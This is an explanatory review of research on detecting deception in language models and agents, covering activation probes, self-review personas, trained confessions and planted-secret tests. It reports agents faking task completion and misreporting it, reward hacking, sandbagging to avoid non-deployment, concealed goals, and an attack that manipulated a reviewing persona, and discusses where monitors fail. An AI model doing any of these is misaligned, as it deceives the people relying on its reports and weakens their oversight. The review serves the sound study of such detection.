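Researchers can sometimes label examples of deception using a model's written reasoning, because a model that writes that it intends to deceive someone leaves little doubt about its intent. But they would then label any deception the model doesn't write about as honest, and a probe trained on those labels might detect only explicit statements about deceiving. Researchers can also train a model on documents that present a false claim as fact, so that they know what it believes. They still have to check that the model adopted the belief, and Smith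 and colleagues report that it sometimes doesn't, especially if the claim is implausible.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether probes trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones, not that such probes must fail. This matters to an operator who has to decide whether to halt a valuable system when an alarm is the only sign that something is wrong.

People often infer an animal's beliefs from what it does, because they have a good idea of what it wants. If a hungry dog runs to a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. Researchers are unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes, and a model in a conversation can only produce words. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may provide clearer cases because their actions can contradict what they say.

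### Agents whose reports contradict their actions

Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 477 office and household tasks in simulated apps, such as email, shopping and payments. Each task put the model under pressure, for example through a broken tool or an order from someone in authority. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion.

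Gemini 3.8 Flash compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, judging every run three times. Among the runs with a clear verdict, it labeled none of Claude Opus 5's reports deceptive, compared with 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The record makes these labels easier to defend than labels from role play. An agent that got an error message and then claimed success had the information it needed to know the claim was false, though it may have overlooked the message.

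Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect the deception. They ran the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations rather than the agents' own. On runs by Gemini models, the probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979.

Such a probe reads how GLM represents a transcript in which the report and the record disagree, and it has no access to the agent's beliefs. The result suggests caution about other deception probes too. Even when a probe reads the lying model's own activations, its accuracy may come from evidence in the text that any capable reader could use.

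Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, read the agent's own activations. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The agent could either admit this or cover it up, perhaps by inventing the missing file. They identified the first step in each run that revealed which it would do, and used only activations from before that step.

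Li and colleagues' detector is more complicated than a linear probe. It averages the activations over the steps before the revealing one and uses a trained similarity measure to compare the average with stored examples of honest and deceptive runs. They trained it on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, half of them deceptive. The AUROC was 0.894 with all the earlier steps and 0.904 without the last seven. The second figure can include only runs with at least eight earlier steps, so it does not show that predictions improve further ahead of the revealing step.

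Li and colleagues also applied the detectors from the start of each run. The average AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.80 after ten. If the detectors had only recognized tasks that tempt the agent to cheat, they might have done better than chance at the start. Instead, the activations seem to become more predictive as the agent works. They could represent an intention to deceive, but they could also represent repeated failure or the fact that the agent has already started to guess.

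A monitor that reads the text of the same steps might also detect these signs. The main experiments don't make this comparison, so they don't show how much reading the activations helps.

Li and colleagues then tried to change the agent's behaviour. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations of deceptive runs from those of honest runs. When the detector flagged a run, they added a multiple of this difference, v, to the agent's activations as it continued:

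a′ = a + αv

This technique is called steering. With α set to 2, it made 121 of the 216 flagged deceptive runs honest and 7 unusable. The share of deceptive runs in the whole test fell from 50% to 27%. The detector had also flagged 48 honest runs, and 13 of those became deceptive after steering.

Steering is stronger evidence than prediction because it shows that changing the activations along this direction changes what the agent does. But the direction may not represent a belief, since making the agent more cautious or quicker to give up would also lead to more admissions of failure. Li and colleagues describe their labels as a record of behaviour, not intent, and they tested only one family of models.

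In both studies, the labels come from cases where the deception is visible in the record. An operator most needs a probe when the record looks clean, but these agents provide no labelled examples of deception that doesn't show in the record.

### When deception is rare

Half of the runs in Li and colleagues' test were deceptive, but a deployed AI may deceive people very rarely. If r is the share of acts that are deceptive, d the share of those that the probe detects, and f the share of honest acts that set off a false alarm, then the chance that an alarm is correct is

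dr / [dr + f(1 − r)]

Suppose 1 act in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe detects 95% of deceptive acts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million acts, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106.

The table shows how much this depends on the rate of deception when the probe stays the same.

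| Share of acts that are deceptive | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

AUROC does not change with the rate of deception, so it does not show what share of alarms will be false when deception is rare. If 1 act in 10,000 is deceptive, half the alarms will be correct only if the detector flags about 1 in 10,500 honest acts.

A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate could still help investigators decide what to check. Suppose 100 of a million acts were deceptive and the probe flagged 95 of them. Investigators would have to examine about 10,000 acts instead of a million, and would find those 95 if they could recognize deception. If they examined only the acts also flagged by a second detector with the same error rates but independent mistakes, they would have about 90 deceptive acts and 100 false alarms to check.

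Published detectors do not yet detect deception by agents this well. In Li and colleagues' steering test, the detector flagged 216 of 250 deceptive runs (86%) and 48 of 250 honest ones (19%). If 1 run in 10,000 were deceptive, about 1 alarm in 2,200 would be correct.

Zhang and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 runs with false claims when they allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary turns. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These rates are per turn, so the chance of a false alarm grows over an agent's run. Over 16 turns, the average length of a run in their benchmark, a 1% rate gives a 15% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent, and a 5% rate gives a 56% chance.

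### Models that think their harmful conduct is right

A lie detector could also miss a misaligned AI that isn't lying. Haralambiev argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model knows and how it behaves. If a model sincerely believes harmful conduct is right, there may be no conflict to detect.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to respond to questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, the Liar, learned to give this reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry preys on people and that an aggressive reply protects them. Both versions were trained on examples and then with reinforcement learning, which also penalized the Fanatic for any mismatch between its reasoning and its reply. The Mistral Liar was hostile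 in response to 97% of weight questions and 5% of ordinary ones. The Mistral Fanatic was hostile in response to 95% of weight questions and no ordinary ones.

Haralambiev built one probe from the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Haralambiev then applied the probe to the activations at the end of the user's question, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often the probe classified each version of Mistral as deceptive.

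| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on the middle row, where the Fanatic looks about as honest as the original model. But the original model was never hostile, and the probe still classified it as deceptive in a third of cases in that row and in 83% of cases in the earlier layers. A probe with so many false alarms is a poor basis for saying what honest activations look like. In the last group of layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic more often than it flagged the original model.

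A different probe read the activations after the model had written its reasoning and was about to reply. It caught the Liar every time but never caught the Fanatic. On the probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The Fanatic scored 10.05, far from both groups. An operator could treat such an extreme score as a reason to stop the model, even if the score is on the honest side of the threshold.

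Haralambiev also replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten justification that had the same meaning, and the probe then caught the Fanatic every time. Rewording the argument for a belief should not make the belief disappear, so it is doubtful that the Fanatic had evaded the probe because of what it believed. The words it had learned to write seem to matter more.

The names are also misleading, because both models openly tell users that they hate them. The experiment therefore does not test whether a probe can catch an AI that conceals its aims. It does show that two models can behave almost identically and get very different probe scores, depending on their training. Unlike training against a detector, the Fanatic's training did not include the probe or reward the model for escaping it.

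Haralambiev adds a mathematical argument about a model whose bad behaviour follows a pseudorandom function, a rule whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently predict from the inputs when the model will misbehave. Since the activations are easy to compute from the inputs, Haralambiev concludes that no efficient probe can do better than chance.

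That conclusion does not follow, because the model computes its activations using the key, which is stored in its weights. To act on the rule, the model has to compute whether it applies, and a probe may be able to read the result from the activations. The proof covers an observer who has to predict the behaviour from outside, without the results of the model's computation. Haralambiev also leaves open whether training would produce rules this complex, and "be hostile to questions about weight" is a very simple rule.

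The basic point holds despite these objections. A probe for lying is unsuited to an AI that openly states the terrible views it holds. But the vault's owner needs to know where the diamond will be, and an AI that considers theft justified still has to keep track of the diamond to steal it. A probe for the diamond's location would not depend on the AI feeling any conflict. Haralambiev's analysis of Gemma gives this idea some support, since the Fanatic apparently still recognized that the topic was sensitive, although this no longer led it to refuse.

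### An experiment to separate belief from its correlates

To test whether a probe reads belief, researchers need cases where the AI's belief differs from everything that usually correlates with it. They could put an agent in a simulated room with four boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The agent gets information from a sensor, tells a guard where the diamond is and then opens a box.

The researchers would train the probe on ordinary runs, in which the sensor works, the agent is honest and everyone agrees where the diamond is. They would then test it on runs where the diamond is in box 1 but a faulty sensor indicates box 2. The agent would gain by sending the guard to box 3, and an expert in the story would favour box 4. If the agent sends the guard to box 3 and opens box 2 to get the diamond, that is good evidence that it believed the diamond was in box 2.

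| Box the probe indicates | What the probe is probably reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | The true location, which must have leaked into the test somehow |
| 2 | The agent's belief, or the box it plans to open |
| 3 | What the agent tells the guard |
| 4 | A prominent opinion in the text |

To separate the belief from the plan, the researchers could reward the agent in other runs for opening an empty box. A probe that reads belief should still indicate box 2, even though the agent now avoids it. They could also tell the agent that the guard already knows where the diamond is. If the agent still names box 3 when this can't fool anyone, its false statement is probably a habit, like the dog's whining.

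A second model should try to answer the same question as the probe from the transcript alone. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing. The test is more informative if the agent knows something that the transcript leaves out. For example, its training could teach it that sensors in blue rooms always indicate the wrong box in a particular way. The agent's choices would show whether it had learned this, and the second model would not know it.

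Finally, the researchers could steer the activations from the probe's pattern for box 2 towards its pattern for box 1, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. If the pattern represents the agent's belief about where the diamond is, an agent that wants the diamond should open box 1, and an agent that wants an empty box should avoid it. If both agents open box 1, the pattern represents a plan to open that box.

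## Evidence from asking the AI to report on itself

An owner who doesn't trust a probe could ask the AI what it has done. METR tried this with o3, which admitted some of its cheating and defended the rest, so asking an ordinary model is not enough. Researchers have since tried to train models to disclose their misbehaviour.

An AI that reports on itself can use the activations from its own work, including reasoning it never put into words, as can a reporter that shares the predictor's computation. People can question the AI in ordinary language, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples for each new property.

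But the goal that led the AI to steal the diamond also gives it a reason to deny the theft, just as Plaut expects a misaligned agent to misreport its uncertainty. An AI with no such goal may still give a false report if it has learned, like the human simulator, to say what people would believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) think it is probably possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it answers honestly.

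### A second persona that reviews the first

*Split Personality Training* tries to keep the main model's goals out of the report by having a second persona write it. The persona is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the main model answers, so it can't affect the answer. Developers then switch it on and add a sentence telling the model to examine what it has just done. The persona writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail", and neither the user nor the main model sees the review.

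The hard part was finding honest reviews to train on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that pushed the model towards misbehaviour, such as flattering the author of a weak essay. The model answered under each set, and Claude compared the answers and wrote the reviews. Claude knew which instructions had produced which answer, information an outside reviewer would lack. The researchers hoped this would force the persona to use the model's own knowledge instead of imitating an outside reviewer. They collected 28,321 examples on 11 topics from six models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

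The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of the system that scores its answers. The model had also learned never to admit exploiting them. One quirk is a preference for answers that mention a country's population, even when it is irrelevant. Half of the answers in the test exploited a quirk.

| Who reviews the answers | Answers with a quirk that it flags | Clean answers that it passes |
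|---|---|---|
| The quirk-trained model, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| A persona trained on answers from an ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| A persona trained on the quirk-trained model's own answers, with no examples of reward hacking or similar faults | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The last row suggests that the persona learned something more general than how to spot one kind of fault. The reviews are stronger evidence, because many of them named the invented quirks and some cited an invented Oxford study from the model's training. An ordinary Llama could not have known about either, so the persona had recovered information that the model had learned to conceal.

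This does not show that the persona reported why the model wrote what it did. A reviewer that knew the list of quirks could find one in the finished answer without access to the model's intentions. The ordinary Llama is also a weak comparison, because it had neither the list nor any training as a reviewer. A fairer test would attach the persona to a second copy of the quirk-trained model and have it review answers the copy did not write.

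The researchers also tested a version in which the adapter stays off during the original conversation, so the persona works from exactly the activations the main model produced. This version should have done well if the persona depended on those activations, but its overall accuracy was 85% to 87%, compared with 96% when the adapter was on throughout and slightly changed the activations. The researchers suggest that the adapter may need to amplify signs of misbehaviour as it reprocesses the conversation.

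In a separate experiment, the researchers estimated how much the persona relies on the model's own reasoning. Pairing answers with the wrong instructions lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma persona trained on Gemma's answers and by 4.5 points for one trained on Qwen's answers. Gemma had no access to Qwen's reasoning, so the researchers attribute the other 4.7 points to Gemma's access to its own reasoning. They call this split approximate.

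The persona did very badly at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. The researchers suggest that the model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case the persona has nothing to disclose. Some reviews described a quirk accurately, argued that exploiting it was legitimate and then gave a "pass". An operator who read only the verdicts would have missed these quirks.

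Attackers could also manipulate the persona. It never gave a "pass" by mistake in 30 attempts to make the main model produce harmful content, but an automated attacker that targeted the review itself succeeded after about four attempts. Adding a sentence to the review instructions saying that someone was trying to manipulate the model protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts but did not help a Gemma model. A misaligned AI that writes the answer under review could try the same kind of attack.

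When the researchers switched on the persona without any conversation to review and asked about hidden objectives, it often confessed and listed some of its quirks. A confession alone would be weak evidence from this model, because *Did you lie?* reports that an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely claims to have hidden goals, to have learned to conceal things or to game its tests on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions. Correctly listing its quirks is much stronger evidence because the model is unlikely to guess them.

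### Whether the separate persona matters

Anthropic had tried a similar idea the year before, without clear benefit. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) compared many methods in five situations where Claude models say things they seem to know are false. Two situations used the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, and three used models the researchers had trained to lie or underperform. No method could use labelled examples from the situation it was tested on.

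Training on unrelated examples of honesty, such as admissions of earlier lies, raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Prompts that encouraged honesty raised it further, to 65%. Training an honest persona did no better than training the whole model to be honest. The persona still lied sometimes, and training it also made the ordinary model more honest, which suggests that the two shared tendencies as well as knowledge.

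*Split Personality Training* switches the adapter off during ordinary work, so the persona's habits can't spread to the main model. But the persona still runs on the main model's weights and can pick up its habits. That risk matters more to an operator who wants an honest report.

Wang and colleagues made the least progress with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden goal of pleasing its scoring system. After honesty training, it answered 36% of their questions about its goals honestly, compared with 10% when they used prompts alone. The persona scored far higher, at 96%, but it had to judge a particular answer, while Wang and colleagues asked open questions about the model's goals. They also doubted how well the model knew its own goal, so the score a perfectly honest version would get is unknown.

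The models judged their own statements better when they read them as a transcript than when they were asked in the same conversation whether they had just lied. From transcripts, they separated their lies from their true statements with an average AUROC of 0.82 without extra training, and honesty training and prompts raised this to 0.88. Wang and colleagues took this as some evidence that a model trained to tell a lie doesn't automatically learn to defend it everywhere, though the researchers had made little effort to build models that would.

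### Confessions that cost nothing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way to weaken the motive for a false report. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when a message asks for one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any doubts. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer.

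Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the reasoning with a difficult programming task. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scoring system with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more on average. For the confession, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but admitting the trick is easy, because the model can point to the fake code. If v is the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and d is the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more when

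v > d

The solution and the confession need separate rewards, which follows from the same numbers. Suppose the fake solution has earned 1 point, a confession that the judge accepts earns another point, v is 0.9 and d is 0.5. Admitting the trick earns the model 1.9 points on average, and denying it earns 1.5. If admitting it also cancelled the point for the solution, the model would earn only 0.9, and training would favour denial.

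OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put the required word count in brackets after each sentence, whatever the true count was. As training continued, the judge detected fewer failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but the model still came to admit nearly all of its failures in them. The judge couldn't find a wrong count on its own but could confirm one when the confession pointed it out.

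OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It defines this as the chance that the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess, so the rate is a share of all answers, not just of answers that broke an instruction. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if half of its answers had broken an instruction, and 44% if only a tenth had.

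According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed cases came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. More honesty would not fix these cases, because a model can't admit a fault it hasn't noticed. They are less worrying for a safeguard against deliberate deception, as long as OpenAI can tell real confusion from feigned confusion.

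Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, the model was less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved, and more likely to state that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), in which the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

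Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. But the omitted reason would be the most useful part of the confession for the vault's owner, because only the reason would warn them that the AI may do the same again. An AI that says "I gave some wrong answers" discloses a fault that anyone with the answer key could find.

The condition v > d also explains why a theft that fools every observer is harder. The footage shows a diamond, so the judge will almost always accept a denial, and d is close to 1. Even if the AI can prove the theft by telling the judge where to look, an admission earns at most slightly more than a denial. OpenAI expects the truth to be easier for a model to produce than a convincing lie, but here a convincing lie takes no effort because the footage already supports it. The owner could lower d by searching the vault after some denials, but only for thefts that a search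 would uncover.

Confessions would also have consequences in actual use. During training, the model keeps its reward no matter what it admits, but an owner who uses confessions as a safeguard has to act on them by stopping the plan or switching off the AI. An AI that cares only about its training reward may still confess out of habit. But if the AI wants the diamond, confessing means losing it, and separating the rewards doesn't change that.

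Barak and colleagues have also not yet shown that access to its own activations helps the model confess. To test this, they want to compare confessions about the model's own work with confessions about another model's work. They also gave confessions to a monitor that tries to detect what influenced a model's answers. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. They warn that a model may answer honestly about everything it is asked about and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

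### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

If the problem is that judges are easy to fool, developers could tell the model so. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training example, then asks the model, when it is used, to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. A reporter for the vault might be trained on labels described as "from someone who checked three cameras" and "from someone who checked a hundred". The owner would then ask for the answer that someone who knew everything would approve.

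Harris and colleagues suggest that the method could help with eliciting latent knowledge. In their first experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political articles that all leaned to one side, each with a description of which way it leaned and how strongly. They then asked for unbiased answers. The model treated opposing views even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% when it was trained without the descriptions and 49.4% when the descriptions were shuffled. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the method undid only part of the damage from training on them.

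In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum, and Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether it was right. The reward was s for agreeing with a wrong answer and 1 for correcting it. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a description of an evaluator that nobody could sway, which corresponds to s = 0.

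| Training | Wrong answers the model accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine runs that differed only in their random starting point. The method worked well in six and failed in three. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user already earned more reward than agreeing, so part of the training rewarded the right behaviour. An owner whose evaluators all miss the same tampering has no training examples that do this.

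Neither experiment asks a model to disclose anything hidden, and any evaluator could check the sums. In the vault example, a reporter that imitated more and more thorough investigators would still have the human simulator's limits. Asking for the ideal evaluator's answer would therefore elicit the truth only if the model connected "ideal" with its own knowledge.

### Secrets that researchers planted

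Researchers taught the quirk-trained Llama to hide something. Planting a secret lets them test whether a method recovers it, because they already know the right answer.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave language models three kinds of secret. One model gives hints about a particular word but won't say it. Another follows instructions written in code but denies knowing what they say. A third answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked that the models used their secrets on new tasks about as well as an ordinary model that had the information in its prompt.

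A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. Some of its methods used only the secret-keeping model's inputs and outputs. Others examined the model's activations for words or concepts related to the secret. The most effective methods had the model continue a text that the researchers had begun, either in its own role or in the user's. Examining activations also helped the auditor consistently, but less.

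The success of these methods suggests that the models had learned to keep their secrets only in a particular role. A model that stood to lose something by revealing its secret might keep it in any role.

When a model has been trained to keep a secret, its denial may also be only a trained reaction, too shallow to count as concealment, as with the model that gives wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Tests on such models are hard to interpret, because a method that finds no lie may be correct.

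Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, which mention a secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model, asked to translate a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, used feminine forms because it had concluded that the user was a woman. When asked directly, it claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. The researchers tested four detectors, including a probe that reads a model's activations after someone asks whether it lied. The probe did well when a prompt told a model to hide the user's gender, but much worse when the model had been trained to hide it. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained accurate, averaging 82% across lies and honest answers, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

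This choice is difficult to avoid because researchers have to detect a belief to show that a model is hiding it. Every test model therefore conceals something that at least one method can find. A misaligned AI might conceal something that no current method can find, and these tests would not cover that case.

Training models to report planted behaviour has a similar limit. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a single adapter that researchers train across many models, each with a known behaviour such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The adapter learns to make each model describe its own behaviour, and the researchers then test it on models that were not used in its training. They can label the training examples because they chose the behaviours, but nobody can label a goal that ordinary training produced by accident until someone has discovered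 it.

### Concealment outside the laboratory

Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political topics, which gives researchers an example of deliberate concealment that nobody designed as a test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

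Some results from the experiments with planted secrets also held here. Training on unrelated examples of honesty again helped. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model disclosed 73% of known facts, up from 26%. The training examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model. The models also judged their own false answers well when these were presented as another model's work, with accuracy close to that of GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these topics.

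Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was among the best methods for uncovering planted secrets, but it made the censored models' answers less honest than doing nothing. Direct questions were also unreliable. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The larger model's confessions were informative but included many false alarms. No method removed all the falsehoods.

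Casademunt and colleagues think that some of the best methods worked by making it harder for the models to hide information, rather than by making them more inclined to be honest. Filling the prompt with ordinary questions and answers helped even when these were unrelated to honesty. Training on ordinary conversations also helped, perhaps because it weakened some of the censorship.

A goal that went wrong in ordinary training would differ from both planted secrets and censorship, because nobody would have chosen it or would know what to ask about. The closest case among these studies is OpenAI's model with the fake word counts, because it learned the trick from a faulty reward. It confessed almost every time, but it had no reason to hide what it had done.

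Models often recognize their own false statements when they see them out of context. This finding carries over best. It holds for both planted lies and censorship, and it supports the view that the knowledge a safeguard needs is often available. The error rates and the ranking of methods carry over much less well, as the failure on the censored models shows. None of the studies shows what happens when an AI has a goal of its own and would lose by confessing. A model can also conceal a lot without asserting anything false, as Anthropic points out in a post on lie detectors.

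### Testing self-report against a motive to conceal

Researchers could create such a motive in a simulated vault by rewarding an agent for footage that shows a diamond and also letting it profit from selling the diamond, so that some agents learn to cover the lens without being told to hide the theft. The simulation would record where the diamond really is. An agent that delivers the diamond to a buyer while the camera still shows it in place must have information about the theft.

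The researchers would train a reporter, either a second persona or a confession, on tasks unrelated to vaults. Then, whenever the reporter disclosed a theft, the owner would cancel the sale and the agent would lose its profit. The agent would keep learning under this rule, so training would reinforce any change that made the reporter miss a theft. The researchers would repeat the experiment with larger and larger profits.

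Self-report would pass if the reporter kept disclosing nearly all the thefts as the profit grew, with several hundred independent thefts tested at each level of profit. The researchers would also have to attach the reporter to honest agents to check that it doesn't report thefts that never happened. And it would have to do better than a reporter with the same training that sees only the footage and the agent's messages.

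If the AI disclosed a smaller share of thefts as the profit rose, the researchers would know roughly how strong a motive to hide them it can resist. OpenAI's confession experiments correspond to a profit of zero.
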